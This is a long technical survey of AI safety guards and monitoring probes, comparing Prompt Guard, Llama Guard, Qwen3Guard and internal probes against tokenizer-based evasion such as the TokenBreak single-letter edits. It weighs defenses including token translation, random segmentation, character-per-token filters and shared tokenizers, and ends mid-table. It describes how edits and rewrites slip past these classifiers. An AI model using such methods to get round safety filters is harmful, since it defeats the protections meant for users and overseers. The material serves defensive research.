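*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared both versions on three public benchmarks. AgentDojo and τ-bench simulate AI agents that use tools such as calendars and shop databases, and BIPIA hides instructions in emails, tables and answers to coding questions. The table gives the percentage of attacks caught at a 1 percent false alarm rate, with Meta's own result for comparison.

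| Test set | Version 1 | Version 2, 86M | Version 2, 22M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's English jailbreaks | 21.2 | 97.5 | 88.7 |
| AgentDojo | 9.5 | 69.4 | 60.9 |
| τ-bench | 2.9 | 57.9 | 60.8 |
| BIPIA | 36.0 | 10.4 | 31.7 |

The new version is much better on both agent benchmarks but worse on BIPIA. One likely reason for the decline on BIPIA is that Meta dropped the "injection" class, which it had found too broad to be useful. Prompt Guard 2 targets only explicit attempts to override instructions, while many BIPIA attacks are just requests for an unrelated task. This can't be the whole explanation, because the 22M model has the same two classes and nearly matches the first version on BIPIA.

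At the default threshold, the first version flagged 31.9 percent of harmless AgentDojo tool outputs, while the two new models each flagged 0.6 percent or less. These outputs are structured records in which spacing helps show the layout. Deleting the spaces evidently didn't make the new models flag such records by mistake, though the low rates don't measure how well the models process them.

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested the 86M model on attacks with character-level changes. The model caught 32 percent of them, compared with 37 percent of the attacks in the general test set. The study's other three ready-made detectors all caught a larger share of the altered attacks than of the general ones. The study didn't pair the altered attacks with unaltered copies, so the choice of prompts may explain some of the difference. It also didn't test added spaces, the one kind of edit that the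 new normalizer is sure to handle.

A Unigram tokenizer does not make a guard safe in general. *TokenBreak* (2025) reports that Unigram classifiers lost no detections, but Chester found in June 2025 that Prompt Guard 2 could also be misled. Chester tested individual prompts and did not measure a failure rate.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test that isolates the tokenizer change. A proper test would train two copies of the guard on the same examples with the same loss, one with the old normalizer and one with the new. Comparing the two versions of Prompt Guard on altered text wouldn't be enough, because the new loss might itself make the guard less confident that unfamiliar fragments are harmless. Since the new normalizer's design already implies a benefit on text with added spaces, the most useful result would be how much accuracy the guard loses on normally spaced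 text.

Meta doesn't seem to have released a version after Prompt Guard 2. In August 2026, it still listed Prompt Guard 2 as the current model and told developers to migrate to it. Many may not have, since the download page for the first version, *Prompt Guard 86M*, shows about 4.5 million downloads.

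## Trials of remedies that keep the guard's vocabulary

A developer who gives a guard a new vocabulary also has to train new rows in its embedding table. Some remedies avoid this by keeping the existing vocabulary. A program can change which of the existing tokens the guard receives (token translation), the developer can fine-tune the guard on more varied segmentations, or a filter can block text that splits into unusually small pieces. Researchers have tried all three, but only HiddenLayer's tests of token translation used the kind of classifier that serves as a guard.

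### Token translation

HiddenLayer published this defense in *TokenBreak*, together with the attack. A Unigram tokenizer first splits the text, and a program looks up each piece in the guard's vocabulary. If the piece is there, the guard receives its token ID. If not, the guard's own tokenizer splits the piece further, and the guard receives the resulting IDs. The guard's network doesn't change, so it doesn't need retraining.

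A WordPiece guard might normally split "ogarden" into og, ##ar, ##d, ##en, whereas Unigram splits it into "_o" and "garden". The published steps don't cover the word-start marker, but the program presumably removes it, because WordPiece vocabularies don't use it. The guard then receives "o" and "garden", as if somebody had typed "o garden". This "garden" has the same number as in a correctly spelled message, so the guard uses the row it learned from its gardening examples. Translation would restore the 95 percent probability that the simple classifier gave "How often should I water my garden?", up from 27 percent for the misspelled version.

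HiddenLayer tested translation on the six BPE and WordPiece classifiers from its main experiment, using the same datasets. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Classifier | Detections before edits | Missed after edits | Missed with translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPE, prompt injection | 622 | 13 (2.09%) | 0 (0%) |
| BPE, spam | 981 | 42 (4.28%) | 40 (4.08%) |
| BPE, toxicity | 784 | 198 (25.26%) | 148 (18.88%) |
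| WordPiece, prompt injection | 588 | 70 (11.90%) | 1 (0.17%) |
| WordPiece, spam | 992 | 783 (78.93%) | 295 (29.74%) |
| WordPiece, toxicity | 785 | 597 (76.05%) | 180 (22.93%) |

The mean loss fell from 33.09 to 12.63 percent. Most of that improvement came from the WordPiece classifiers, whose mean loss fell from 55.6 to 17.6 percent. The BPE classifiers' mean loss fell only from 10.5 to 7.7 percent, and the BPE spam classifier recovered just two texts.

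BPE guards may have gained less because their tokens usually include the space before a word. Once Unigram has cut "garden" out of "ogarden", a WordPiece guard receives its usual token for the whole word. A BPE guard learned the word in mid-sentence as " garden", with a leading space. The translated piece has no space, so it gets a different token ID, or is split again if the vocabulary has no "garden" without a space. This doesn't explain why the BPE spam classifier gained almost nothing while the BPE injection classifier recovered all 13 of its texts. Perhaps the stray letters themselves caused most of the spam misses, rather than the broken words.

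The remaining misses also weaken HiddenLayer's explanation of why its Unigram classifiers missed nothing. With translation, the WordPiece classifiers received much the same pieces as a Unigram classifier would, but they still missed 476 of 2,365 texts. Either translation garbles some of the text, or the Unigram classifiers had another advantage, such as better training.

Translation can garble even unaltered text. In one of HiddenLayer's examples, Unigram splits the correctly spelled "Revoked" into "_R" and "evoked", while WordPiece keeps "revoked" as one token. A WordPiece guard given the translated text would therefore receive "r" followed by "evoked", or by pieces of it. The guard learned the meaning of "revoked" from the single token and probably did not encounter this pair in training. Similarly, if Unigram splits "gardener" into "garden" and "er", the guard may receive "er" as a separate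 word, the interjection, instead of "##er", which marks a word ending. Fine-tuning the guard on translated text would probably help, but the remedy would lose the advantage of needing no retraining.

### What translation does to false alarms

HiddenLayer tested only texts that the classifier should flag, so the test couldn't measure false alarms. Translation could well increase them. Suppose someone asks "Who was Jack Teagarden?", about the jazz trombonist, and Unigram splits the surname into "Tea" and "garden". After translation, the guard can't distinguish this from a question about a tea garden. The simple classifier starts from −2 and adds 4 for "garden", so the total is 2 and the probability of a gardening question is 88 percent. Without translation, WordPiece might split the name into fragments with no weight, and the probability would be 12 percent.

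A guard could also become less likely to flag harmless text if translation breaks up words that used to count as evidence. The same change would make it miss unaltered texts that it used to catch. HiddenLayer doesn't report a detection rate for unaltered texts with translation, so the effect on both kinds of error in ordinary use is unknown.

It is also unclear whether HiddenLayer searched for new edits once translation was in place or reused the old ones. If it reused them, the 12.63 percent figure is weak evidence of how translation would perform against an attacker who knows about it.

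### Random segmentation in training

Another approach keeps the guard's tokenizer but trains the guard on split words. During fine-tuning, the guard sometimes receives "garden" as one token and sometimes as "gard" and "en", with the same label, so it can learn that the fragments mean the same as the word. After training, the tokenizer returns to its normal segmentation, and the guard runs as fast as before.

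Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita (2019) introduced a way to do this with BPE in *BPE-Dropout*. At each step, the tokenizer lists the merges it could apply, removes each one with probability *p*, and applies the highest-priority merge that is left. It stops when the list is empty. If *p* is 0, this is ordinary BPE, and if *p* is 1, every word is split into single characters. Provilkov and colleagues usually set *p* to 0.1.

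With *p* = 0.1 and the six merges from the earlier "ogarden" example, "garden" stays whole about 66 percent of the time. In another 7 percent of cases, the tokenizer drops the last merge, leaving "gard" and "en". The remaining cases are finer splits, such as "gar", "d" and "en".

Such pieces are often unfamiliar to a model trained in the usual way. Provilkov and colleagues found that ordinary BPE seldom leaves common strings as separate tokens, because it nearly always merges them into longer ones. With BPE-dropout, these strings appear as separate tokens much more often.

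The researchers tested this on translation by giving each word in the test sentences a 10 percent chance of having one character removed, added or replaced. The misspellings lowered the scores of four ordinary models by about 3 points each on BLEU, which measures similarity to human translations out of 100. Models trained with dropout lost between 1.7 and 2.2 points, although they had never trained on misspellings. Training with dropout took longer, because it made the training sequences about 25 percent longer and most models needed more steps.

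BPE-dropout requires a list of merges, which WordPiece doesn't use. *MaxMatch-Dropout* (Hiraoka, 2022) makes the WordPiece tokenizer randomly ignore vocabulary entries as it looks for the longest match. If it ignores "garden", it may split the word into "gard" and "##en".

### StochasTok and uniform sampling

*StochasTok* (Sims, Foster and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler method that works with any tokenizer. The tokenizer first splits the text as usual. A program then picks a token at random and, if possible, replaces it with two tokens from the vocabulary that spell the same string. It repeats this step a set number of times, by default one-tenth of the number of tokens. "Garden" might become "gard" and "en", and a later step might split "gard" into "gar" and "d".

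Sims and colleagues mainly wanted to teach models about the letters inside words. A 50-million-parameter model pretrained with StochasTok learned to answer questions such as which of four words contains the most of a given letter almost perfectly. The same model pretrained normally did not, but it did after 2,000 further training steps with StochasTok. The researchers left robustness to spelling mistakes for future work.

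Steger and colleagues studied robustness in April 2026 and found two flaws in StochasTok's sampling. First, it can't produce every valid segmentation. Even if "re", "vol" and "ution" are all in the vocabulary, StochasTok can't split "revolution" into them unless "revol" or "volution" is in the vocabulary too. Second, it favours some splits over others. If one of two tokens can be split in only one way and the other in four, StochasTok picks each token half the time, so the first token's only split comes up four times as often as each of the second token's splits.

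The two proposed replacements are StochasTok-Uni and Uniform-K. StochasTok-Uni sets the number of splits for each token, then chooses with equal probability among all the ways to make that many splits. Uniform-K sets the number of splits for the whole text and chooses with equal probability among all segmentations that match it, including ones with pieces that cross the original token boundaries.

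In their main test, a Llama model fine-tuned with canonical tokenization lost 29.8 percentage points of accuracy under random segmentation, falling from 94.0 to 64.2 percent on questions about letters and word lengths. The table shows the change in accuracy for models fine-tuned with random splits, and its columns give the average number of splits per token in training.

| Training method | 0.1 splits | 0.5 splits | 1 split |
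|---|---|---|---|
| StochasTok | −11.7 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| StochasTok-Uni | −8.8 | −0.1 | +1.4 |
| Uniform-K | −4.8 | −0.6 | +2.8 |

With enough splits in training, all three methods removed almost all of the loss. Accuracy on normally segmented questions stayed between 93.6 and 96.2 percent, so the protection did not clearly reduce it. The sampling method mattered mostly when splits were rare.

Training made a bigger difference when the researchers searched for the segmentation of each question that would lower accuracy the most. The canonically trained model got only 6.1 percent right, while a model trained with Uniform-K got 69.6 percent. But an attacker can't choose a guard's segmentation through a chat window.

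The gains are likely to be smaller for a guard. Smaller pieces make letters easier to count, which is probably why some models in the table did better on randomly split questions. A guard has to recognize what a text is about, and splitting words doesn't make that easier. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* reports that robustness to unusual segmentations varies substantially between tasks, so results on letter questions may not carry over to a guard.

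Random segmentation can also hurt a model's performance if developers use it from the start of pretraining. Steger and colleagues pretrained a 50-million-parameter model with an average of 0.5 splits per token. Its perplexity on normal text, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens it was choosing between, was 53, compared with 30 for a normally trained model, partly because it also had to learn to predict split words. On the everyday spelling variations collected by Altıntaş and colleagues, its overall accuracy fell slightly, from 37.5 to 36.2 percent. But on questions with neighbouring-key typos, it improved from 29 to 41 percent, apparently five more correct answers out of 41. These questions are the closest Steger and colleagues come to testing real misspellings, and there are far too few of them to show whether random segmentation helps.

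### The theoretical bound

Steger and colleagues also derive an upper limit on how much a model's output can change when its tokens change. For a network with one layer and at most *k* changed tokens, the limit is

γ = √2 ‖*W*‖ (*d* / (*d* − 1))² *C*₁*C*₂ √*k*.

Here *W* is the embedding table and ‖*W*‖ is the most it can stretch a difference between inputs. *d* is the number of values per token, so the term in brackets is very close to 1 for any real model. *C*₁ and *C*₂ depend on the weights in the rest of the network and limit how much that part can magnify a difference.

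The square root comes from writing each token as a column of numbers, with a 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. Replacing one token moves the 1, so the old and new columns differ in two places and are √2 apart. With *k* replaced tokens, the total distance is at most √(2*k*). The embedding table multiplies this distance by at most ‖*W*‖, and the rest of the network by at most the remaining terms. The bound on the effect of changing four tokens is therefore twice the bound for changing one.

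The bound doesn't show that random segmentation helps, because the training method doesn't appear in it and can lower it only by changing the weights. The evidence that random segmentation makes a model less sensitive to how a word is split comes from a separate measurement. The fine-tuned model's internal values for different segmentations of the same word were closer together after random segmentation than after normal training.

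The proof also has a gap, because it treats a new segmentation as replacements at fixed positions. Splitting "garden" in two lengthens the sequence and shifts every later token by one position, which may change many columns rather than one. The square-root rule therefore suits swapped tokens better than it suits the splits that matter for a guard.

### The nearest tests to a guard

No published study appears to have trained a guard with random segmentation and then tested it on altered text. The closest experiments use BERT to classify harmless text.

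Hiraoka fine-tuned BERT on seven English classification datasets, including product reviews and tweets. Random segmentation improved the score on every one, but only by 0.03 to 1.27 points. These results show that the method does little harm to a WordPiece classifier, but they don't show whether it protects one against deliberate misspellings, because the test texts contained none.

Amazon researchers Sengupta, Krone and Mansour (2021) studied misspellings in *On the Robustness of Intent Classification and Slot Labeling*. Their BERT model identifies what a user wants, such as playing music, and picks out details such as the artist's name. They trained it on words randomly split in two in one condition and on artificial misspellings in another. They then tested it on requests in which about 15 percent of the words contained real human misspellings.

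On a set of questions about flights, the ordinary model identified the user's intent in 97.4 percent of the misspelled requests. Training on random splits and training on misspellings each raised this to 97.6 percent. The F1 score for picking out details rose more, from 86.5 to 92.7 with random splits and to 94.6 with misspellings. On the original requests, training on random splits lowered intent accuracy from 97.9 to 95.7 percent, while training on misspellings lowered it to 97.4. On a second dataset, of requests to a voice assistant, random splits worsened results on the original requests and on every kind of altered request.

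Random splits hardly improved the labelling of whole requests, which is closer to a guard's job than picking out names. However, the ordinary model had little room to improve, and the misspellings were not chosen to fool it. A guard facing deliberate edits might gain more.

There is also a reason to expect only partial protection from random segmentation, which splits the correct spelling of a word. The guard may learn to recognize "garden" from the pieces g, ar, d, en. If the tokenizer splits "ogarden" into og, ar, d, en, the guard would have to recognize the word from the last three pieces alone, because no split of "garden" contains "og". Training on misspelled examples covers this case directly, but it can also make a guard flag harmless typing errors, as the false alarms of HiveTraceGuard-Pro suggest.

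### Counting characters per token

A filter can also look for signs of fragmentation without changing the guard. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, October 2025) describes a filter that flags any text whose average number of characters per token is below a threshold. Common words are usually single tokens, so ordinary English has a high average. Text in a cipher contains few common strings, so the tokenizer splits it into short pieces. In one example, a 613-character passage became 128 tokens in plain English (4.8 characters per token) and 294 tokens in a simple cipher (2.1 characters per token).

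Researchers at the software company JFrog collected about 20,000 English prompts and encoded each in five ways, including writing it backwards. They tested four BPE tokenizers and chose a threshold for each.

| Tokenizer | Threshold (characters per token) | Accuracy on all texts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.9% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.7% |

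Encoded texts outnumbered ordinary ones by five to one, so flagging everything would have scored 84 percent. The results for each encoding are more informative because they compare equal numbers of encoded and ordinary texts. With the GPT-4o tokenizer, accuracy was 99.6 percent for four of the five encodings. An identical score on such different encodings suggests that the errors were mostly the same ordinary prompts each time. In that case, the filter caught nearly all the encoded texts and wrongly flagged about 0.8 percent of the ordinary ones. Zychlinski and Kainan seem to have chosen the thresholds on the same prompts they used to measure accuracy, so accuracy on new text might be slightly lower.

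The filter adds almost no computation, because the service has to tokenize the text anyway. It works poorly on Chinese and Arabic, where even ordinary text has few characters per token. The researchers suggest first detecting such scripts with GPT-2's tokenizer, which often splits a single character into several tokens.

### Why one added letter escapes the filter

A misspelling like "ogarden" affects one word, while the filter averages over the whole text. Suppose a text has *N* characters and *T* tokens, and *m* words each gain one letter and split into four tokens where there used to be one. The average becomes

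(*N* + *m*) / (*T* + 3*m*).

For the passage with 613 characters and 128 tokens, one such word lowers the average from 4.79 characters per token to 4.69 (614/131). At least 31 words, more than a quarter of the passage, would have to break in this way to bring the average below that tokenizer's threshold of 2.92.

Even a short message can pass. "How often should I water my garden?" has 35 characters and would typically be eight tokens, an average of 4.4 characters per token. If "garden" is changed to "ogarden" and that becomes four tokens, the average is 36/11, or 3.3, still above all four thresholds. If the tokenizer instead splits "ogarden" into "o" and "garden", the average falls only to 4.0, but the familiar token survives, so there is less to worry about.

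Zychlinski and Kainan propose a version for texts that are only partly encoded. It calculates the average separately for each run of, say, five tokens. In the misspelled question, the last five tokens are " og", "ar", "d", "en" and "?". Counting the space, they have nine characters, an average of 1.8 per token, so this version would flag the message.

But ordinary text also contains runs of short tokens. In "Who edited J. R. R. Tolkien's letters?", the initials probably become " J", ".", " R", "." and " R", which average only 1.6 characters. A threshold low enough to pass this question would also pass the one about the "ogarden". The researchers illustrate the five-token version with an example but don't report how often it flags ordinary prompts. They also tested only whole texts in a cipher or other encoding, so the accuracy of over 99 percent doesn't measure performance on single misspelled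 words.

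## Survey and argument: should a guard share the protected model's tokenizer?

Token translation, random segmentation and fragmentation filters all leave the guard with a different tokenizer from the protected model. A developer can remove the difference by building the guard from a language model that uses the protected model's tokenizer. Several companies have released guards like this, mostly because they fine-tuned one of their own language models and kept its tokenizer.

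### Which guards match which models

Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters and uses the same tokenizer as two of the models it protects, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*. NVIDIA's *Llama Guard 4 12B* (2025) describes the guard as a cut-down Llama 4 Scout, which would explain the match.

Google's *Model Page* describes ShieldGemma, three guards built on Gemma 2. They compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word, so they don't need to write an answer. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) introduces two guards fine-tuned from its open gpt-oss models. The table's entries for both families rest on the assumption that each guard kept its base model's tokenizer, as fine-tuned models nearly always do. The vocabulary sizes for Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 come from Altıntaş and colleagues. The sizes of the encoder guards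 exclude the embedding table.

| Guard | Built on | Tokenizer | Parameters | Same tokenizer as a likely protected model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Llama 4 Scout | Llama 4's BPE | 12B | Llama 4 yes, Llama 3 no |
| Llama Guard 3 | Llama 3 models | BPE, 128,000 | 1B, 8B, 11B | Llama 3 yes, Llama 4 no |
| ShieldGemma | Gemma 2 | BPE, 256,000 | 2B, 9B, 27B | Gemma 2 yes, Gemma 3 no |
| Qwen3Guard | Qwen 3 | BPE, 152,000 | 0.6B, 4B, 8B | Qwen 3 yes, Qwen 3.8 no |
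| gpt-oss-safeguard | gpt-oss | gpt-oss's BPE | 20B, 120B | gpt-oss yes |
| Prompt Guard 2 | mDeBERTa-v3 or a smaller DeBERTa | Unigram, spaces deleted | 22M, 86M | No |
| DeBERTa-v3 classifiers | DeBERTa-v3 | Unigram, 128,000 | 86M | No |
| RoBERTa classifiers | RoBERTa | GPT-2's BPE, 50,000 | 86M | Only very old models |
| BERT and DistilBERT classifiers | BERT, DistilBERT | WordPiece, 30,000 | 44M to 86M | No |

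Each language-model guard matches the tokenizer of one generation of one model family. The newer Qwen3.8-27B has a much larger vocabulary than Qwen 3, so Qwen3Guard no longer matches the latest Qwen models. Google's text guard does not match Gemma 3 either. Google DeepMind's *ShieldGemma 2* describes a newer guard built on Gemma 3, but that guard checks images.

Encoder guards share a tokenizer with almost none of the language models they might protect. RoBERTa took its vocabulary from GPT-2, and Altıntaş and colleagues note that Meta's OPT, a 2022 language model, also reused GPT-2's tokenizer. A RoBERTa guard would therefore segment text as OPT does, but few companies still run OPT.

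### Guards that score every token

Chatbots usually show their answers as they generate them, so a guard that checks only the finished answer may stop a harmful one too late. Some guards therefore classify the answer after every token. For these guards, a shared tokenizer has a practical advantage apart from spelling.

A guard that writes its verdict as text is poorly suited to this. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) points out that writing a label after each token would multiply the cost by the length of the label. Its guard instead adds a small classifier to Qwen3.5-0.8B. At each position *t*, the network produces a list of 1,024 values, *h*ₜ, and the classifier computes

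*p*ₜ = softmax(*Wh*ₜ + *b*),

where *W* and *b* are learned and softmax turns the two resulting scores into probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe". The network works from left to right, so *h*ₜ depends only on the text up to that point. One pass over an answer therefore gives a verdict for every possible stopping point.

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a similar guard called Qwen3Guard-Stream. Training it required finding where each harmful answer first became harmful. The team cut answers off at successive tokens, had several language models continue them, and looked for the point at which at least 85 percent of the continuations were unsafe or borderline. Because an innocent opening can also lead to harmful continuations, they also required a large model to classify the text up to that point as unsafe.

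On English answers, the streaming guards averaged F1 scores between 79.2 and 81.8, compared with 82.0 to 83.9 for the versions that read the whole answer first. In 86 percent of the harmful answers tested, the first flagged token was in the sentence where human annotators had marked the start of the harm. The streaming version also needs much less computation to monitor an answer as it is generated. For comparison, the team simulated monitoring with the ordinary guard by sending it the whole answer so far after every 32 tokens. For a 320-token answer, that guard would read 32 + 64 + … + 320 = 1,760 tokens, while the streaming guard reads 320.

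Frequent verdicts also create more chances for a false alarm. *NExT-Guard* (2026), which compares several streaming guards, counts an answer as unsafe if the guard flags it at any point. If a guard wrongly flags each token with probability *f*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm in *T* tokens is

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵀ.

If *f* is one in a thousand, the chance of at least one false flag in 500 tokens is 39 percent, assuming independent errors. The Qwen team requires two flagged tokens in a row, which would reduce the chance to about 0.05 percent under the same assumption. Neighbouring verdicts depend on nearly the same text, so the real reduction must be smaller.

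Qwen3Guard-Stream takes token IDs as input, so Qwen recommends it for models that share Qwen 3's tokenizer. With any other model, the developer has to convert the tokens to text and re-tokenize that text as it arrives. Suppose the protected model writes "gard" and then "en", and the guard's vocabulary contains "garden". By the time "en" arrives and the right token becomes "garden", the guard has already processed "gard". The service can either wait for the end of each word, which delays the guard slightly, or rewind the guard to the point before "gard".

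### Probes inside the protected model

Internal probes have no tokenizer of their own and rely on the protected model's, so they are tied to that model more closely than a separate guard that shares its tokenizer. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both published detailed reports on internal probes in January 2026.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for blocking requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. At every token, the system's probe computes a weighted sum of the model's internal values from all layers, using learned weights, and converts it to a probability. It averages the scores over time so that one odd token can't trigger a refusal.

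This takes very little computation. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 values per token in each layer, the researchers estimate about 377,000 operations per token. A separate guard with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

A probe on Claude Sonnet 4 and separate guard classifiers were tested on about 7,000 jailbreak attempts, with each classifier set to refuse 0.1 percent of a collection of ordinary conversations. About 1.4 percent of the attacks succeeded against the probe, nearly as few as against a guard fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate guards did.

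Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, studied probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In very long prompts, a probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt missed 99 percent of the attacks, because a short request barely changes the average. A 100-token request makes up a tenth of a 1,000-token prompt but only about 0.01 percent of a 900,000-token one. The researchers' preferred probe, which uses the highest average over any ten tokens in a row, missed 3 percent.

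That probe did about as well overall as asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the prompts, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google has since deployed probes in Gemini. But when another model rewrote the attacks to disguise them, the probe missed 42 percent, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21 percent.

The second figure comes from Gemini 2.5 Flash guarding itself, so the guard and the protected model received the same tokens and were equally able to read them. The guard still missed a fifth of the disguised attacks. These disguises relied on meaning rather than spelling, so the result doesn't show how a guard with a matching tokenizer would handle "ogarden", but it does limit how much protection anyone should expect from matching.

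### What sharing a tokenizer would fix

The strongest reason for sharing a tokenizer is that the guard and the protected model would always segment a string the same way. A stray letter that breaks up a word for the guard would also break it up for the protected model. An attacker could no longer look for spellings that only the guard's tokenizer handles badly.

How much this helps depends on how well the protected model reads broken words. Let *b*_G be the share of altered words that the guard's tokenizer breaks up, and *b*_P the share that the protected model's tokenizer breaks up. Let *r*_G and *r*_P be the chances that each model still recognizes a word after it has been broken up. Assume for simplicity that both models always recognize unbroken words and that all these events are independent. A dangerous miss occurs when the guard fails to recognize a word that the protected model understands.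 With different tokenizers, the probability of this is

*b*_G (1 − *r*_G) × [1 − *b*_P (1 − *r*_P)].

If the guard adopts the protected model's tokenizer, it becomes

*b*_P (1 − *r*_G) × *r*_P.

The table uses invented figures. The protected model's tokenizer breaks up 40 percent of altered words, and the guard recognizes half of the words that are broken up for it.

| Guard's tokenizer | Words broken for the guard | Dangerous misses if the protected model reads 95% of broken words | Dangerous misses if it reads none |
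|---|---|---|---|
| Its own, breaks words easily | 80% | 39% | 24% |
| Its own, rarely breaks words | 5% | 2% | 1.5% |
| Shared | 40% | 19% | 0% |

Large language models read most misspelled English without much trouble. When *r*_P is close to 1, the two formulas differ only in *b*_G and *b*_P, so the better tokenizer for the guard is the one that breaks up fewer words. Sharing then helps if that is the protected model's tokenizer and hurts if it is the guard's own. If the protected model couldn't read broken words at all, sharing would be a perfect defense against this kind of edit, because any word that fooled the guard would be useless to the attacker.

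Another argument for sharing is that the guard's base model already learned the shared vocabulary in pretraining. Llama Guard 4, for instance, inherits what Llama 4 Scout learned about Llama 4's tokens. This is an advantage over giving an encoder a new tokenizer and training its embedding table from scratch, but not over keeping the encoder's original tokenizer, because models such as DeBERTa-v3 also learned their own vocabulary in pretraining.

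Token-by-token scoring is a valid but modest reason for a guard to share the protected model's tokenizer. Re-tokenizing text as it arrives is awkward, but a developer only has to solve the problem once. Converting a fixed list of tokens is easier. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) transfers a weighted list of safety-related tokens from one language model to others by turning each token into text and re-tokenizing it. Some tokens split into several, and different tokens sometimes become the same one, so the method adjusts the weights to avoid double-counting. The conversion happens once per model and adds negligible overhead.

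### Objections to sharing

The most serious objection is that identical tokens don't give a small guard the protected model's understanding. In the controlled experiments, the smallest of three models with the same tokenizer lost more than twice as much accuracy to noise as the largest. A supporter of sharing can reply that it removes one of two causes of failure, and that developers know how to work on the other by using a larger guard or training on misspelled examples. This reply holds if the shared tokenizer is at least as good as the one it replaces. Otherwise, sharing removes the mismatch but gives the guard more words broken into pieces.

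Two models with the same tokenizer might also fail on the same strings. If a spelling produces tokens that are rare in any text, both models will have had little training on them. This is harmless when the protected model can't understand the text. But the model might still understand the request and, because of the odd tokens, not recognize it as one to refuse. A guard with the same weakness would then be a poor second line of defense.

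Anthropic's results suggest that models with the same tokenizer can still fail on different texts. Cunningham and colleagues ranked the attack attempts by each classifier's score and compared the rankings. The probe and the Haiku-based guard agreed less than two separate guards did. The report doesn't name the tokenizers, but the programmer Simon Willison concluded in April 2026 that Claude Opus 4.7 was the first Claude model with a changed tokenizer (Willison (2026), in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*). If he is right, the probe on Sonnet 4 and the guard based on Haiku 4.5 received the same tokens. Their difference must then have come from something else, such as the probe's access to a larger model's internal values. Shared tokens may still cause some shared failures.

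Matching tokenizers is difficult in practice because one guard often protects many models. Meta offers Llama Guard 4 as a direct replacement for the larger Llama Guard 3 models, including for services that run Llama 3, whose tokenizer has a much smaller vocabulary than Llama Guard 4's. A company that offers its customers five language models might need five guards, each with its own threshold and pattern of false alarms. It might need fewer, because developers sometimes reuse each other's tokenizers. For example, EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B shares its tokenizer with the Pythia models and MPT-7B-8k. A company with access to its models' internal values could also train a probe for each model. Probes take little compute to run, but the company would have to retrain and retest each one whenever its model changed.

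Matching is also hard to maintain. Willison quotes Anthropic as saying that Opus 4.7's new tokenizer produces up to 1.35 times as many tokens as before from the same input. A guard based on Haiku 4.5 that matched Opus 4.6 would have stopped matching at that update. Anthropic can retrain its own guards. Its customers can count tokens through a public service, but they can't build a matching guard from token counts alone. Outside developers who use closed models often can't share the model's tokenizer for this reason.

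Guards that share a modern language model's tokenizer tend to be large. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* lists 21 billion parameters, 3.6 billion of them active per token, and the model needs a GPU with 16 GB of memory. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the guards when label quality matters more than speed. Smaller guards with matching tokenizers exist, but the embedding table for a large vocabulary makes up much of their parameter count. If Qwen 3.5's vocabulary is the same size as Qwen 3.8's, HaloGuard 2.0's embedding table has 248,320 × 1,024 entries, or about 254 million parameters, nearly a third of the model.

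This matters less than it seems to, because a table lookup takes almost no computing time. A guard's size also makes little difference to its accuracy on ordinary text. On Google's own set of prompts, ShieldGemma's F1 score rose only from 82.5 to 83.0 between the 2-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions. Neither Google's results nor the Qwen team's show whether small guards are as accurate as large ones on misspelled text, where the gap would probably be widest.

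### How the proposal fits existing tests

The HiddenLayer experiment in *TokenBreak* counts against the view that sharing the protected model's tokenizer protects a guard. The Unigram guards did best, although most language models use BPE. The RoBERTa guards lost some detections even though they used BPE, like Qwen3-0.6B, which stood in for the protected model. Similarly, Meta's second Prompt Guard handles added spaces better because its tokenizer differs more from the protected model's.

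Although RoBERTa and Qwen 3 use the same algorithm, their vocabularies are very different, so none of the nine guards shared the protected model's tokenizer. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a guard with Qwen 3's exact tokenizer would have done better or worse than the RoBERTa guards. The results do suggest that a guard can resist these edits without sharing, as long as its tokenizer keeps familiar words whole. This agrees with the formulas above for a protected model that reads nearly everything.

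Probes can test whether sharing a tokenizer is enough, because they can receive the same tokens as the protected model. David and colleagues' probe did, and a few typos per message still lowered its detection rate, though some of that loss may come from a probe being a much simpler classifier than a full guard. Guards built on language models have also failed under non-canonical tokenization. A language model can produce such tokenization itself, writing "gard" and "en" where its tokenizer would normally produce "garden", so there is some risk in passing its tokens straight to a matching guard. Re-tokenizing the finished text would give the guard the usual token again.

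A direct test would fine-tune two guards from the same small language model, one with its original tokenizer and one retrained with the protected model's. Both would need the same amount of pretraining after the change, or the comparison would mostly measure how well the new embedding table had been trained. The test would count only altered texts that the protected model still understood. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published such a test.

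### Two guards with different tokenizers

A service could run two guards whose tokenizers split text differently and block a message if either one flags it. A spelling that breaks a word into pieces for one guard may keep it as a single token for the other.

The benefit depends on how often both guards miss the same text. If they miss shares *m*₁ and *m*₂ of the altered texts, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the share that both miss is

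*m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ* √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) *m*₂(1 − *m*₂)).

The same formula gives the share of harmless messages that both guards flag. The service blocks a harmless message if either guard flags it, so its false alarm rate is the sum of the two guards' rates minus that overlap. The table assumes that each guard alone misses 20 percent of altered texts and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless messages.

| Correlation | Missed by both | Harmless messages blocked |
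|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 2.0% |
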